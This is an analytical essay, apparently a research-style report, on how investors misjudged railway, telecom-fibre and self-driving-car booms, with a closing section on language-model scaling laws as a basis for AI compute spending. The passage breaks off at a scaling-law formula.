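Share prices peaked much earlier. Campbell's index of established railways rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 on 8 August 1845. It fell 18% by the end of November, held steady through 1846, then fell to 734 by the end of 1850. The autumn fall coincided with the potato blight, a rise in the Bank of England's discount rate from 2.5% to 3.5%, and a surge in new proposals. In November *The Times* printed a list of 1,263 new projects that would together cost £563 million, roughly a year's GDP.

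Dividends peaked almost two years after share prices, rising from an average of 4.4% of par value at the start of 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then falling to 2.9% at the end of 1850. An investor who held established railway shares for those eight years and reinvested the dividends would have gained about 7%, compared with 57% from other large companies.

### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko argues that investors could have used simple arithmetic to discover the problem. Tax records implied that stagecoach passengers in England and Wales travelled about 358 million miles in 1834, a figure published in a well-known reference book. If that distance doubled and each mile brought in two pence, passengers nationwide would pay about £6 million a year. Goods might add £3 million. Yet the traffic takers' forecasts for individual lines added up to at least £24 million. Investors who expected a 10%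 return on £200 million to £400 million of capital needed even more revenue, £30 million to £60 million.

Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, so the £9 million ceiling was much too low, because the method left out economic growth. Still, the calculation would have exposed the double counting, and the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a similar one in the *Edinburgh Review* in October 1846. He pointed out that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year to pay even 5%, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million, but investors carried on.

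Among the better-known critics, *The Times* and *The Economist* warned that railways would drain money from the rest of the economy, and the MP and businessman James Morrison feared that the railways would make monopoly profits. Neither concern would have put off an investor looking for a high return.

Campbell judges investors less harshly after comparing share prices with dividends. For each of 417 weeks, he compares the dividend yields of established railways with those of 22 other large companies, allowing for size and risk. A low yield means that a share is expensive relative to its current dividend. On this measure, railways were significantly overpriced in 80 weeks. The overpricing disappears when he allows for the dividend growth that companies actually achieved over the next two years, but reappears in 41 weeks when he uses growth over six years. Campbell calls this "myopic rationality",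 meaning that investors priced shares sensibly given what they expected but could only see a short way ahead.

A share's value depends heavily on how long high dividends last. As a rough example, suppose investors want a 5% return and a share has just paid £5. If the dividend rises by 20% in each of the next two years and then stays at £7.20, the share is worth about £143. If the dividend instead falls to £3 after four years and stays there, the share is worth only about £74. Investors who correctly predicted the first two years but not the later fall could pay almost twice what the share was worth.

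Campbell's test is limited because it uses later dividends as a stand-in for investors' expectations. With only about 40 companies a week, it could also easily miss moderate overpricing. It leaves out the new companies, which had no dividends to compare. Campbell finds that, relative to the capital paid in, their shares were cheaper than those of established lines, but shares in a line that was going to earn almost nothing could still be overpriced.

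*Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) examines who the investors were, using the subscriber lists that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Merchants provided 31% of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, provided 1.2%. About 3,200 people who subscribed both early in the boom and near its peak supplied almost half the money. However, the 1846 list includes only people who subscribed at least £2,000, so it leaves out small investors just when they were most likely to join. Subscribers could also sell their holdings to less experienced buyers, though the subscribers remained legally responsible for later payments.

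Odlyzko and Campbell disagree about whether a careful investor could have foreseen the effect of so many new lines. The investors' experience doesn't settle this, because Odlyzko never claims that they were mostly fools, and his examples include Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. Campbell thinks it was hard to predict how many lines Parliament would approve or how well they would do. Odlyzko thinks the failure was certain by mid-1846 but concedes that the case was weaker a year earlier. Since shares peaked in August 1845, his argument is a stronger criticism of the people who kept funding construction than of those who bought at the peak. It also applies to share prices in 1846, which would still fall by almost half.

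This case fits poorly with Pástor and Veronesi's explanation that shares fall because a successful technology exposes the whole economy to its risks. Campbell points out that, under their model, volatility should have been greatest when railway shares reached their low in April 1850, but it peaked in 1845 and 1848. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, also find little support for the explanation.

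### Why building continued after prices fell

Part of the delay was administrative. Promoters had to submit plans by the end of November, Parliament considered them the following year, and construction usually began about a year after approval. The lines that Parliament approved in 1846 were planned when share prices were near their peak. In 1847 the railways employed about twice as many construction workers as the British Army had soldiers, according to Odlyzko.

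Selling shares in instalments also kept money coming in. A subscriber typically paid a 10% deposit and received a certificate, and the company demanded the rest in instalments, known as calls, as work proceeded. On a £50 share, the deposit was £5, leaving £45 to pay. If buyers came to think that the finished share would be worth £55, the certificate would be worth about £10. A 10% rise in the share's expected value could therefore double an early investor's money, and a 10% fall could wipe it out.

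Suppose investors realised that a share would be worth only £30 once the railway was finished. Someone who had paid £5 would rather lose it than pay another £45, but original subscribers were legally liable for the calls once Parliament had incorporated the company. Someone who had already paid £30 had a reason to continue even without that obligation, because another £20 would secure a share worth £30, while a half-built railway might be worth almost nothing. Odlyzko gives this as the main reason spending stayed high in 1850, when shareholders had lost their enthusiasm. Technology companies' leases on unfinished data centres could have a similar effect.

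Many investors also misread the fall in prices. Dividends kept rising until 1847, and a common explanation for weak share prices was that people were selling to meet their calls, so prices would recover once construction ended. By Odlyzko's account, even the financial crisis of autumn 1847 had little effect on railway spending, although spending fell by a quarter the following year. Many companies borrowed at high rates or issued preference shares, whose holders received dividends first, so ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses. Charlotte Brontë, who held shares in the York and North Midland, wrote in 1849 that they had once risen from £50 to £120 and now stood at £20.

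People often defend bubbles by pointing out that the 1840s bubble left Britain with a railway network. The historians Harford consulted for *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025) were less sure that a bubble was a good way to build a network. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the process was wasteful but thinks central planning would probably have produced an even less efficient system, because so few people at the time understood how demand would grow.

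In 1846 Morrison suggested that within 20 or 30 years, railways might make a profit of £28 million a year on £560 million of capital. They reached that amount of capital in 1872 and that profit in 1875. Investors in 1846 were counting on profits of that size by about 1850.

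## Internet traffic claims and the telecom boom

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies raised hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it to lay optical fibre across the country and under the oceans. The fibre companies and their backers relied heavily on the claim that traffic on the whole internet doubled every 100 days, whereas railway promoters in the 1840s had forecast traffic separately for each line. The claim was nearly true in 1995 and 1996 but wrong from 1997 on. Two researchers pointed out the error in print in 1998, before companies had laid most of the fibre.

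### Where the figure came from

Until the end of 1994, the US government's National Science Foundation funded the long-distance links that join local networks, known as the internet's backbone, and published how much traffic they carried. Private carriers then took over and did not publish their figures. In a 2001 presentation, CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, complained of "no real data since 1995".

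Internet traffic grew rapidly at that time, as web browsers and flat monthly fees brought in millions of users. Coffman and Odlyzko (1999) estimate in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, equivalent to doubling every 110 days. Both worked at AT&T's research laboratory, and Odlyzko later reconstructed the railway promoters' methods.

The 100-day figure came from UUNET, which ran the world's largest internet backbone and belonged to the phone company WorldCom. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, 2002) traces the figure's first formal appearance to a 1997 white paper by the technology company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell. Inktomi was promoting a product that saved bandwidth by storing copies of web pages, so it had its own reason to stress a bandwidth shortage.

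In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce repeated the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days in *The Emerging Digital Economy*. The department stated it as fact on page 2 and credited it to UUNET on page 8, where the only reference was Inktomi's white paper. The Associated Press then reported the claim with the attribution "the government said". Nobody had taken new measurements as the claim spread, and Coffman and Odlyzko point out that Inktomi's data stopped in 1996.

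UUNET's executives may have been talking about capacity rather than traffic. Odlyzko (2010) explained on a mailing list for network engineers that from 1997 on, O'Dell and UUNET's chairman, John Sidgmore, mostly meant the capacity of UUNET's own network. At a 1998 conference, another industry insider asked Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either of them noticing. In an email at the end of 2000, cited by Odlyzko, O'Dell said traffic was doubling each year and capacity was growing eightfold. Yet that September, UUNET's chief operating officer had told the *Washington Post* that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. WorldCom later denied that it had meant to mislead anyone, according to Dreazen.

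Capacity can grow much faster than traffic. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to the United States and announced that use in the afternoon already exceeded 80 of the 90 megabits a second available. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, and that average weekday use of the link had fallen from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%.

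Rival carriers, regulators and analysts kept repeating the claim. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko describes how James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts in late 2000 as proof that fibre supply could not catch up with demand for years. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book that year that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Two years later Hundt told Dreazen that markets had accepted the claim "lock, stock and barrel". The trade publication ClickZ also found the figure in share-offering documents and the presentations companies gave to sell those shares.

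### Measuring the real growth

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years. A carrier that built for the faster rate but saw the slower one would have almost 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

Coffman and Odlyzko had no access to most carriers' records, so they estimated traffic at the end of 1997 in several ways. About 20 million home users spent 25 hours a month online and downloaded roughly 5,000 bits a second, which comes to about 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total was probably at least 2,000 terabytes. The public exchange points, where carriers passed traffic to one another, handled about 1,200 terabytes. They guessed that this was 30% of backbone traffic, which implies a total of 4,000. The carrier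 MCI reported about 740 terabytes a month and had perhaps 20 to 30% of the market, which implies a total of 2,500 to 3,700. Each method depends on rough assumptions, but traffic at the exchange points had also grown by only about 100% a year since late 1996.

The table sets their later estimates beside what the 100-day claim would have implied from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
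|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The last figure would have required each of America's 150 million internet users to receive about 770,000 bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day.

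Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling" loosely, to mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, or roughly 5-fold to 16-fold over three years. The consulting firm RHK estimated growth of 200% a year, which would be 27-fold over three years, still far below 2,000-fold.

Investors also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko gives the internet only 10% of that network's bandwidth at the end of 1997. Voice calls, growing 10% a year, and private corporate lines and similar services, growing 40%, each had 45%. If internet traffic doubled yearly and the other rates held, total demand would quadruple in four years, which is about what happened. If internet traffic had grown 12.5-fold a year, total demand would have risen about 2,500-fold in those four years.

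Over the same four years, the length of installed long-distance fibre grew 5-fold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much, so potential capacity rose about 500-fold. With 1997 equipment, the new fibre would have roughly matched the growth in demand, so the glut came mostly from the better equipment. A planner who believed the 100-day claim had no reason to worry about that improvement, because if demand grew 2,500-fold, even a 500-fold increase in capacity would leave a severe shortage.

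### From shortage to glut

Quartz (2026) reports that telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in the five years after the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the industry to more competition. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts spending on fibre across the United States alone at over $100 billion. Estimates of the money involved vary widely. In 2002, a witness told the House Financial Services Committee that telecom companies had raised more than $2 trillion from banks and bondholders since 1996.

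By June 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News. The following year Dreazen reported a figure of 2.7%, citing the research firm TeleGeography. Carriers objected that unlit fibre should not count as supply. They had a point, since a company that has already dug a trench may sensibly lay spare strands in it. But prices also fell. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million by mid-2001. Dreazen reported average price falls of 65% in each of two years, which would leave prices at about an eighth of their starting level.

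Most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy, among them Global Crossing, 360networks and XO. So did WorldCom, which had also misstated its accounts by more than $7.4 billion. Level 3 survived, though its shares lost over 95% of their value. In about two years the telecom industry lost nearly 500,000 American jobs and $2 trillion of market value. But Odlyzko notes that total revenue from telecom services was still rising after the crash, and mobile phone companies were booming.

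People eventually used much of the surplus capacity. Google and YouTube, for example, grew in the 2000s helped by cheap bandwidth that earlier investors had paid for. The companies that had gone through bankruptcy could charge less because they had shed their debts. Level 3 used $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett to start buying weaker rivals.

With 2.7% of the fibre in use, traffic that doubled every year would have taken about five years to fill the rest. At the 40% growth that Vint Cerf, a WorldCom executive and internet pioneer, predicted for 2003, it would have taken almost eleven, even with no further improvement in equipment. In 2001 even Coffman and Odlyzko still thought traffic might double every year for the rest of the decade, which was too hopeful if Cerf was right. Growth has since slowed further. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) uses traffic at internet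 exchange points to measure it at 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024.

### Why a correct estimate changed so little

By the time Coffman and Odlyzko first published their estimate in October 1998, many engineers already knew that the 100-day claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the network engineers' mailing list what they remembered. According to his summary of the replies, people who had joined small, fast-growing internet providers in the late 1990s often believed the claim because their own traffic had exploded. Veterans at large carriers didn't believe it, because they could see how much traffic UUNET exchanged with their networks and heard from salespeople and equipment suppliers how fast it was really growing.

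The veterans mostly kept quiet in public, some out of loyalty to a small profession and others because the claim helped them argue for bigger budgets. Managers at Genuity, another large carrier, decided that disputing the claim would hurt the company because outsiders might conclude that Genuity was losing market share.

Genuity's worry shows how people could keep believing the claim despite contrary evidence. Suppose a carrier's traffic doubles in a year when its managers believe the whole internet has grown 12.5-fold. They will calculate that their market share has fallen by 84%, and may decide to build faster. They take their own figures as a sign of failure, when the figures are good evidence against the claim. AT&T's internet division told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year, unaware that the company's own researchers had estimated twofold. Odlyzko met the division's staff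 at the end of 2000 and convinced them that the lower figure was right. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its share was doubling, yet many of them seemed disappointed. They had been using the supposed loss of market share to get more money from head office.

Construction also seemed to confirm the claim. In 1997 equipment makers and local phone companies could not keep up with orders, which held traffic back. Capacity jumped when they caught up in 1997 and 1998, and Odlyzko thinks this made the story of explosive demand more credible. Much as in an information cascade, carriers could see their rivals' new cables but not how empty they were. Carriers also had a reason to build before their rivals. Odlyzko observes in *Internet growth* that if the market grew 16-fold a year, almost no price would seem too high for being first.

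Many of the people best placed to spread the claim made money from the construction of new networks. Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, recommended Level 3 in April 1998, shortly after its shares began trading, and wrote that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Banks collected large fees for financing such companies, and carriers needed investors to believe in future demand.

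It is hard to say how much of the spending the figure caused. Odlyzko calls it "the myth that justified all of the other excesses", but companies also had easy credit and newly opened markets, and some might have built nearly as much with a different justification. The figure's clearest effect was to make doubts easy to dismiss, because anyone who questioned a single network's revenue forecast could be told that the whole country would soon run out of capacity.

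### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outsiders can check claims about AI's abilities much more easily than they could check UUNET's traffic. AI also has a well-known doubling figure, for the length of task that models can complete, but independent researchers measure it and publish their results. Outsiders still depend mostly on companies to disclose how much compute customers use and how full each data centre is. Better usage figures would not show how much that usage is worth. At the end of 2000, American mobile phones carried less than a tenth as much data as the internet backbones, by Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate, but brought in about twice as much revenue as internet connections.

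The hyperscalers' financing looks safer than telecom's did, because they still pay for much of their building with their own cash. Smaller builders depend more on debt, and some chip suppliers help their customers pay, as telecom equipment makers did. The investor Tunguz calculated in October 2025 that such support came to $110 billion at Nvidia, or two thirds of its annual revenue. At Lucent, the leading American telecom equipment maker, it was $15 billion in 2000 after adjusting for inflation, or a quarter of revenue. Nvidia could absorb losses more easily, however, because it generated $15.4 billion of operating cash in a single quarter, while Lucent generated $304 million in the whole year.

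AI chips lose value much faster than fibre. Fibre could sit unused for years and then, with new equipment at each end, carry far more traffic than its owners had planned. Lenders who accept AI chips as collateral assume the chips will hold their value for four to six years, according to Tunguz, so a chip left idle for five years would be worth little. An AI glut should therefore clear sooner than the fibre glut did, but it would leave less for later companies to use, although the buildings and power connections would outlast the chips.

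AI data centres are also much busier than the fibre networks were in 2001, as the higher prices for Oracle's four-year-old chips suggest. Alderson concludes in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* that the fundamentals "look completely different". But the networks of early 1998 may be a fairer comparison. Capacity was then so short that carriers waited close to a year for a new high-speed line, yet three years later 95% of the fibre was unused.

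## Self-driving car tests and their funding

Self-driving car companies began with real demonstrations, unlike the telecom companies of the 1990s, which built for traffic that did not exist. Turning those demonstrations into a driverless taxi service still took about 15 years, and several well-funded companies closed during that time.

The demonstrations started as races organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles competed for $1 million on a desert route from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. None finished, and the best covered less than eight miles. A second race 18 months later drew 195 teams, and five vehicles completed its 132-mile desert course (DARPA, 2014). Stanford University's car won $2 million with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes. The 2007 Urban Challenge took place in a mock town with moving traffic, where vehicles had to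 merge, park and obey traffic laws. Six finished, and a team from Carnegie Mellon University won.

The people who built these cars soon went to work in industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving project in 2009 and hired Chris Urmson, the Carnegie Mellon team's technical director. Urmson later ran the project, then left to co-found a rival, Aurora. Google's project became Waymo, now a subsidiary of Alphabet.

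Finishing a race was weak evidence that a car could work as a taxi. A vehicle that failed once every 132 miles on average had a 37% chance of completing the 2005 course. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) puts the crash rate for American drivers at about 4.7 per million miles, or one every 213,000 miles. A desert breakdown isn't the same as a crash, but a single run could not measure the enormous gap in reliability.

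### Counting human takeovers

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology has failed or the test driver must take over for safety. In 2018, Waymo's cars drove 1,271,587 miles autonomously with about 115 disengagements, or 11,017 miles per disengagement.

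The table compares Waymo with Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned, and Argo AI, which Ford and later Volkswagen funded. The figures come from The Robot Report, Claims Journal (2020), IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), 42how's *Waymo drops out of top five, isn't that a big blow?*, and EnSilica's *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*.

| Miles per disengagement | Waymo | Cruise | Argo AI |
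|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | – |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 10,519 |
| 2021 | about 8,000 | 41,719 | 36,733 |
| 2022 | 17,060 | about 95,900 | closed |

Cruise and Argo have since left the business, although someone judging by the last two rows would have picked Cruise as the winner and might have ranked Argo above Waymo.

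IDTechEx suggests that Waymo's miles per disengagement fell in 2021 mainly because it did much more of its testing in San Francisco. A change of roads can easily have an effect that large. For example, a car that averages 40,000 miles per disengagement in the suburbs and 7,000 in the city would average about 27,200 overall if it did 10% of its driving in the city. With the same software, it would average about 8,400 if it did 80% of its driving there.

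Companies also had different rules for when test drivers should take over. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted by the Detroit News, pointed out that a low figure might only mean a company told its drivers to be cautious. Some companies left out takeovers they later judged unnecessary. *Waymo's Robots Drove More Miles Than Everyone Else Combined* (2019) reports that Apple changed its method halfway through 2018 and began to count only "Important Disengagements", which made its cars look far better.

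Some disengagement rates were based on very little data. The Chinese company AutoX had the best rate in 2021, with one disengagement in 50,108 miles. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady rate, that result is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 9,000 to 2 million miles per disengagement, at 95% confidence. Waymo drove 2.3 million miles that year, so its range is narrower, at roughly 7,000 to 9,000 miles. The data were barely enough to show that AutoX's cars needed less help than Waymo's, even before accounting for differences in the roads they drove.

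The reports also left out simulations and driving in other states. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) notes that they excluded any service under a deployment permit as well, so when a company's cars became good enough for commercial service, their miles no longer appeared in its figures.

Publishing the figures may have changed how companies tested. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt argued that the figures pushed companies towards easier roads, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Urmson told Claims Journal that test drivers might hesitate to switch on the system in a difficult spot. California has now dropped the measure because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to the state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The replacement rules cover system failures, hard braking, stranded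 vehicles and miles driven in commercial service.

### Who believed the ranking

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had long warned against using the reports to compare companies, but journalists did so anyway, often after repeating the warning. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) called the reports "poor tools" for comparing companies, then named Waymo "by far the leader" and listed the rest in order. The Robot Report acknowledged complaints about the definition but still called Apple's performance "amateurish".

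The companies' own opinions of the disengagement rate sometimes changed from one year to the next. In February 2019, Waymo publicised a 50% fall in its rate and wrote that such reports help the state understand how well a self-driving car is doing its job (Waymo, 2019). A year later, when Cruise had nearly caught up, Waymo said, correctly, that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities.

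The market research firm IDTechEx used miles per disengagement to forecast when robotaxis would arrive, so the figures reached people making business plans. Investors in individual companies seem to have given the ranking less weight. Self-driving companies raised more than $1.6 billion in February 2019, the month the 2018 figures came out. Most of it went to Nuro, which raised $940 million from the Japanese investor SoftBank, and Aurora, which raised $530 million. Nuro was fourth in the 2018 ranking and Aurora was twelfth, with a disengagement every 100 miles. Aurora's founders had run some of the best-known programmes in the field, and its investors probably trusted their reputations more than the state's data.

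### The money from 2016 to 2019

GM agreed to buy Cruise in March 2016 after less than six weeks of talks, according to Primack and Korosec (2016), in *GM Buying Self-Driving Tech Startup for More Than $1 Billion*. GM later said it had paid $581 million, but Primack (2016), in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, suspected that GM was defining the price narrowly. Little test data was available. Cruise's cars had driven less than five miles on California's public roads in June 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*.

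Ford followed in February 2017 with a $1 billion commitment to Argo, a company only a few months old. Fear of being left behind would explain the speed of both deals, but a carmaker could also reasonably have concluded that it lacked the engineers to build the software itself.

In May 2018 SoftBank promised Cruise $2.25 billion to help put a commercial fleet on the road from 2019, Fortune (2018) reported. SoftBank's managing partner cited Cruise's fast development and GM's ability to build cars in volume. According to GM, SoftBank would pay $900 million at once and the other $1.35 billion only when the cars were ready for commercial use, which partly protected it against delay. That October, Honda committed $2.75 billion, with $750 million for shares and about $2 billion for joint work over 12 years. The deal valued Cruise at $14.6 billion. Cruise's latest published figure was then 1,254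 miles per disengagement, less than a quarter of Waymo's.

Volkswagen agreed in July 2019 to put $2.6 billion of cash and assets into Argo, at a valuation of more than $7 billion. By then, opinion of the self-driving industry had begun to worsen.

### Waymo's changing value

Morgan Stanley analysts estimated the first three values below, which Shen (2017) reported in *Google Might Be Sitting on a $70 Billion Rival to Uber* and Bloomberg reported in *Waymo valuation slashed on autonomous vehicle tech delays* (2019). The other values come from share sales, the last of which is still under discussion. The 2024 valuation and some of the ride counts come from Sacra, an investment-data firm.

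| Date | Waymo's value, $ billion | Its service at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 70 | Free trial rides near Phoenix |
| 2018 | 175 | Still mostly trial rides |
| September 2019 | 105 | At least 1,000 users, often with a safety driver in the car |
| March 2020 | about 30, reportedly | About 1,500 paying users, usually with a safety driver |
| October 2024 | over 45 | About 200,000 paid rides a week by early 2025 |
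| February 2026 | 126 | Over 400,000 rides a week |
| December 2026 | about 140 | Over 500,000 rides a week |

In 2018, when Waymo had almost no paying customers, Morgan Stanley valued it more highly than investors did in February 2026. The bank cut its valuation in 2019, even though Waymo's disengagement figures were still improving. Its analyst Brian Nowak explained that he had underestimated how long the cars would need safety drivers and how long the service would take to spread. He remained optimistic about the long term.

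Ford and Volkswagen had to keep funding Argo while they waited for self-driving cars to become profitable. They closed it in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's management said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford might not need to develop the technology itself.

Cruise lasted longer, but in October 2023 one of its robotaxis struck a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

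SoftBank had already sold its stake in Cruise to GM, which paid $2.1 billion for it in March 2022 and took over SoftBank's unpaid $1.35 billion commitment (GM, 2022). SoftBank probably made a profit, even though it had invested in a later round in addition to its first $900 million. Its return depended on what GM believed about Cruise's prospects in 2022 and didn't require Cruise to become a viable business.

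Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, in a year when a few very large AI rounds took much of the venture money. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reports that Alphabet was to provide $13 billion of the total, so the price reflects outside investors' judgment less than it might appear. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) describes Waymo's first borrowing, a $5 billion loan in October at a reported 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. Waymo plans to use part of the loan to expand its fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

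### The direction or the date

Companies' forecasts were wrong by years. In 2017 Waymo said it would offer fully self-driving rides within "months" (Low, 2019). The roboticist Rodney Brooks lists Uber's plan to have 75,000 autonomous vehicles in 2019 and the prediction by Tesla's chief executive of a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. Uber fell far short of its target, and Tesla had no robotaxis by its deadline.

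Investors were right that cars would eventually carry paying passengers without a driver, but being wrong about the date was still expensive. If investors want a return of 10% a year, a five-year delay cuts the present value of the same profits by 38%, close to Morgan Stanley's 40% cut. At the 20% a venture fund might want, the cut is 60%. The company also has to cover its losses for five more years, and its investors may stop funding it before then. Waymo's owner had a very profitable advertising business, which may explain Waymo's survival as well as its technology does.

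It is too early to say that investors were right about the profits. Sacra estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $355 million in February 2026, so the $126 billion valuation was about 355 times revenue. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that loss came from spending on expansion, but the division's figures don't show whether Waymo makes money in cities where it is established.

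### Evidence that might have worked better

Paid trips without a safety driver are better evidence than miles per disengagement. They show that the company will accept responsibility for the car's mistakes, that regulators will let it, and that passengers will pay. Nowak's explanation for his 2019 cut also suggests that investors should have watched for companies to remove their safety drivers. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, and Argo never did. This test would have distinguished Waymo from Argo, but it would have given investors no warning about Cruise, which began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022.

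The rate of remote interventions might have been a better warning. After the 2023 crash, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise employees intervened every 2.5 to five miles, according to techyes. This is consistent with Cruise's figure of one disengagement per 95,900 miles, because a remote worker can advise a car without a test driver taking the wheel. But a taxi that needs help this often saves less on wages. The public reports did not include the intervention rate, but investors could have asked for it.

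Crash rates per mile measure safety more directly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of crashes per mile support stronger comparisons than raw counts of crashes or disengagements, if the human drivers being compared face similar roads and conditions. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reports a 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million driverless miles, but the company calculated this figure itself and published it when announcing a funding round.

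Crash data also arrive slowly. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so average human drivers would have a 20% chance of covering 127 million miles without one. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate than human drivers. No robotaxi company had driven nearly that far when GM, Ford and SoftBank made their decisions. With only three companies to compare, an analyst could also easily find a measure that would have predicted which one survived.

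A good crash record on city streets is weak evidence of safety on other roads. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. Waymo said the incidents near one of these sites, on Highway 101, caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in a crash rate. The company then paused freeway rides in every market. Less than three weeks later, it was in early talks to let employees sell about $500 million of shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, 11% above February's, according to 东方财富网's *Waymo洽谈员工股份出售计划 交易估值或达1400亿美元* (2026). The employees would receive the money, so the sale would not fund more cars.

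## Scaling laws, ChatGPT and the first large compute commitments

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for estimating how much better a language model would predict text if it were trained with ten times the compute. Investors in self-driving cars had no good way to estimate how much more money developing a driverless taxi would require. Language model companies could use the rule to plan compute purchases, but not to estimate what the better model would earn.

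### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Researchers measure its errors by its loss. For each token, they take the probability the model had assigned to it, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

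L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, and C₀ is about 310 million. At one petaflop/s-day the loss is 2.66, so the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 7%. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89, and raises the typical probability to a little over 9%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

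These gains are small for the money, but regular. The curve held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, as long as the model was the right size for the budget and had enough training text. A lab could therefore train a series of cheap models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of an expensive one. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of results deviating from the trend at the largest scales they tried, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on deep learning theory, treats such laws as local fits to data, whose slopes can vary with conditions.

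The advice on how to use compute soon changed. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase to train bigger models, so ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They think Kaplan and colleagues underestimated the value of extra text partly because they used the same training schedule for every model, regardless of how much text it was trained on.

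To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, over seven points higher than Gopher. It was also much cheaper to run, because a smaller model needs less compute for each token.

A forecast based on compute alone would have missed the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a curve with a floor:

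L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

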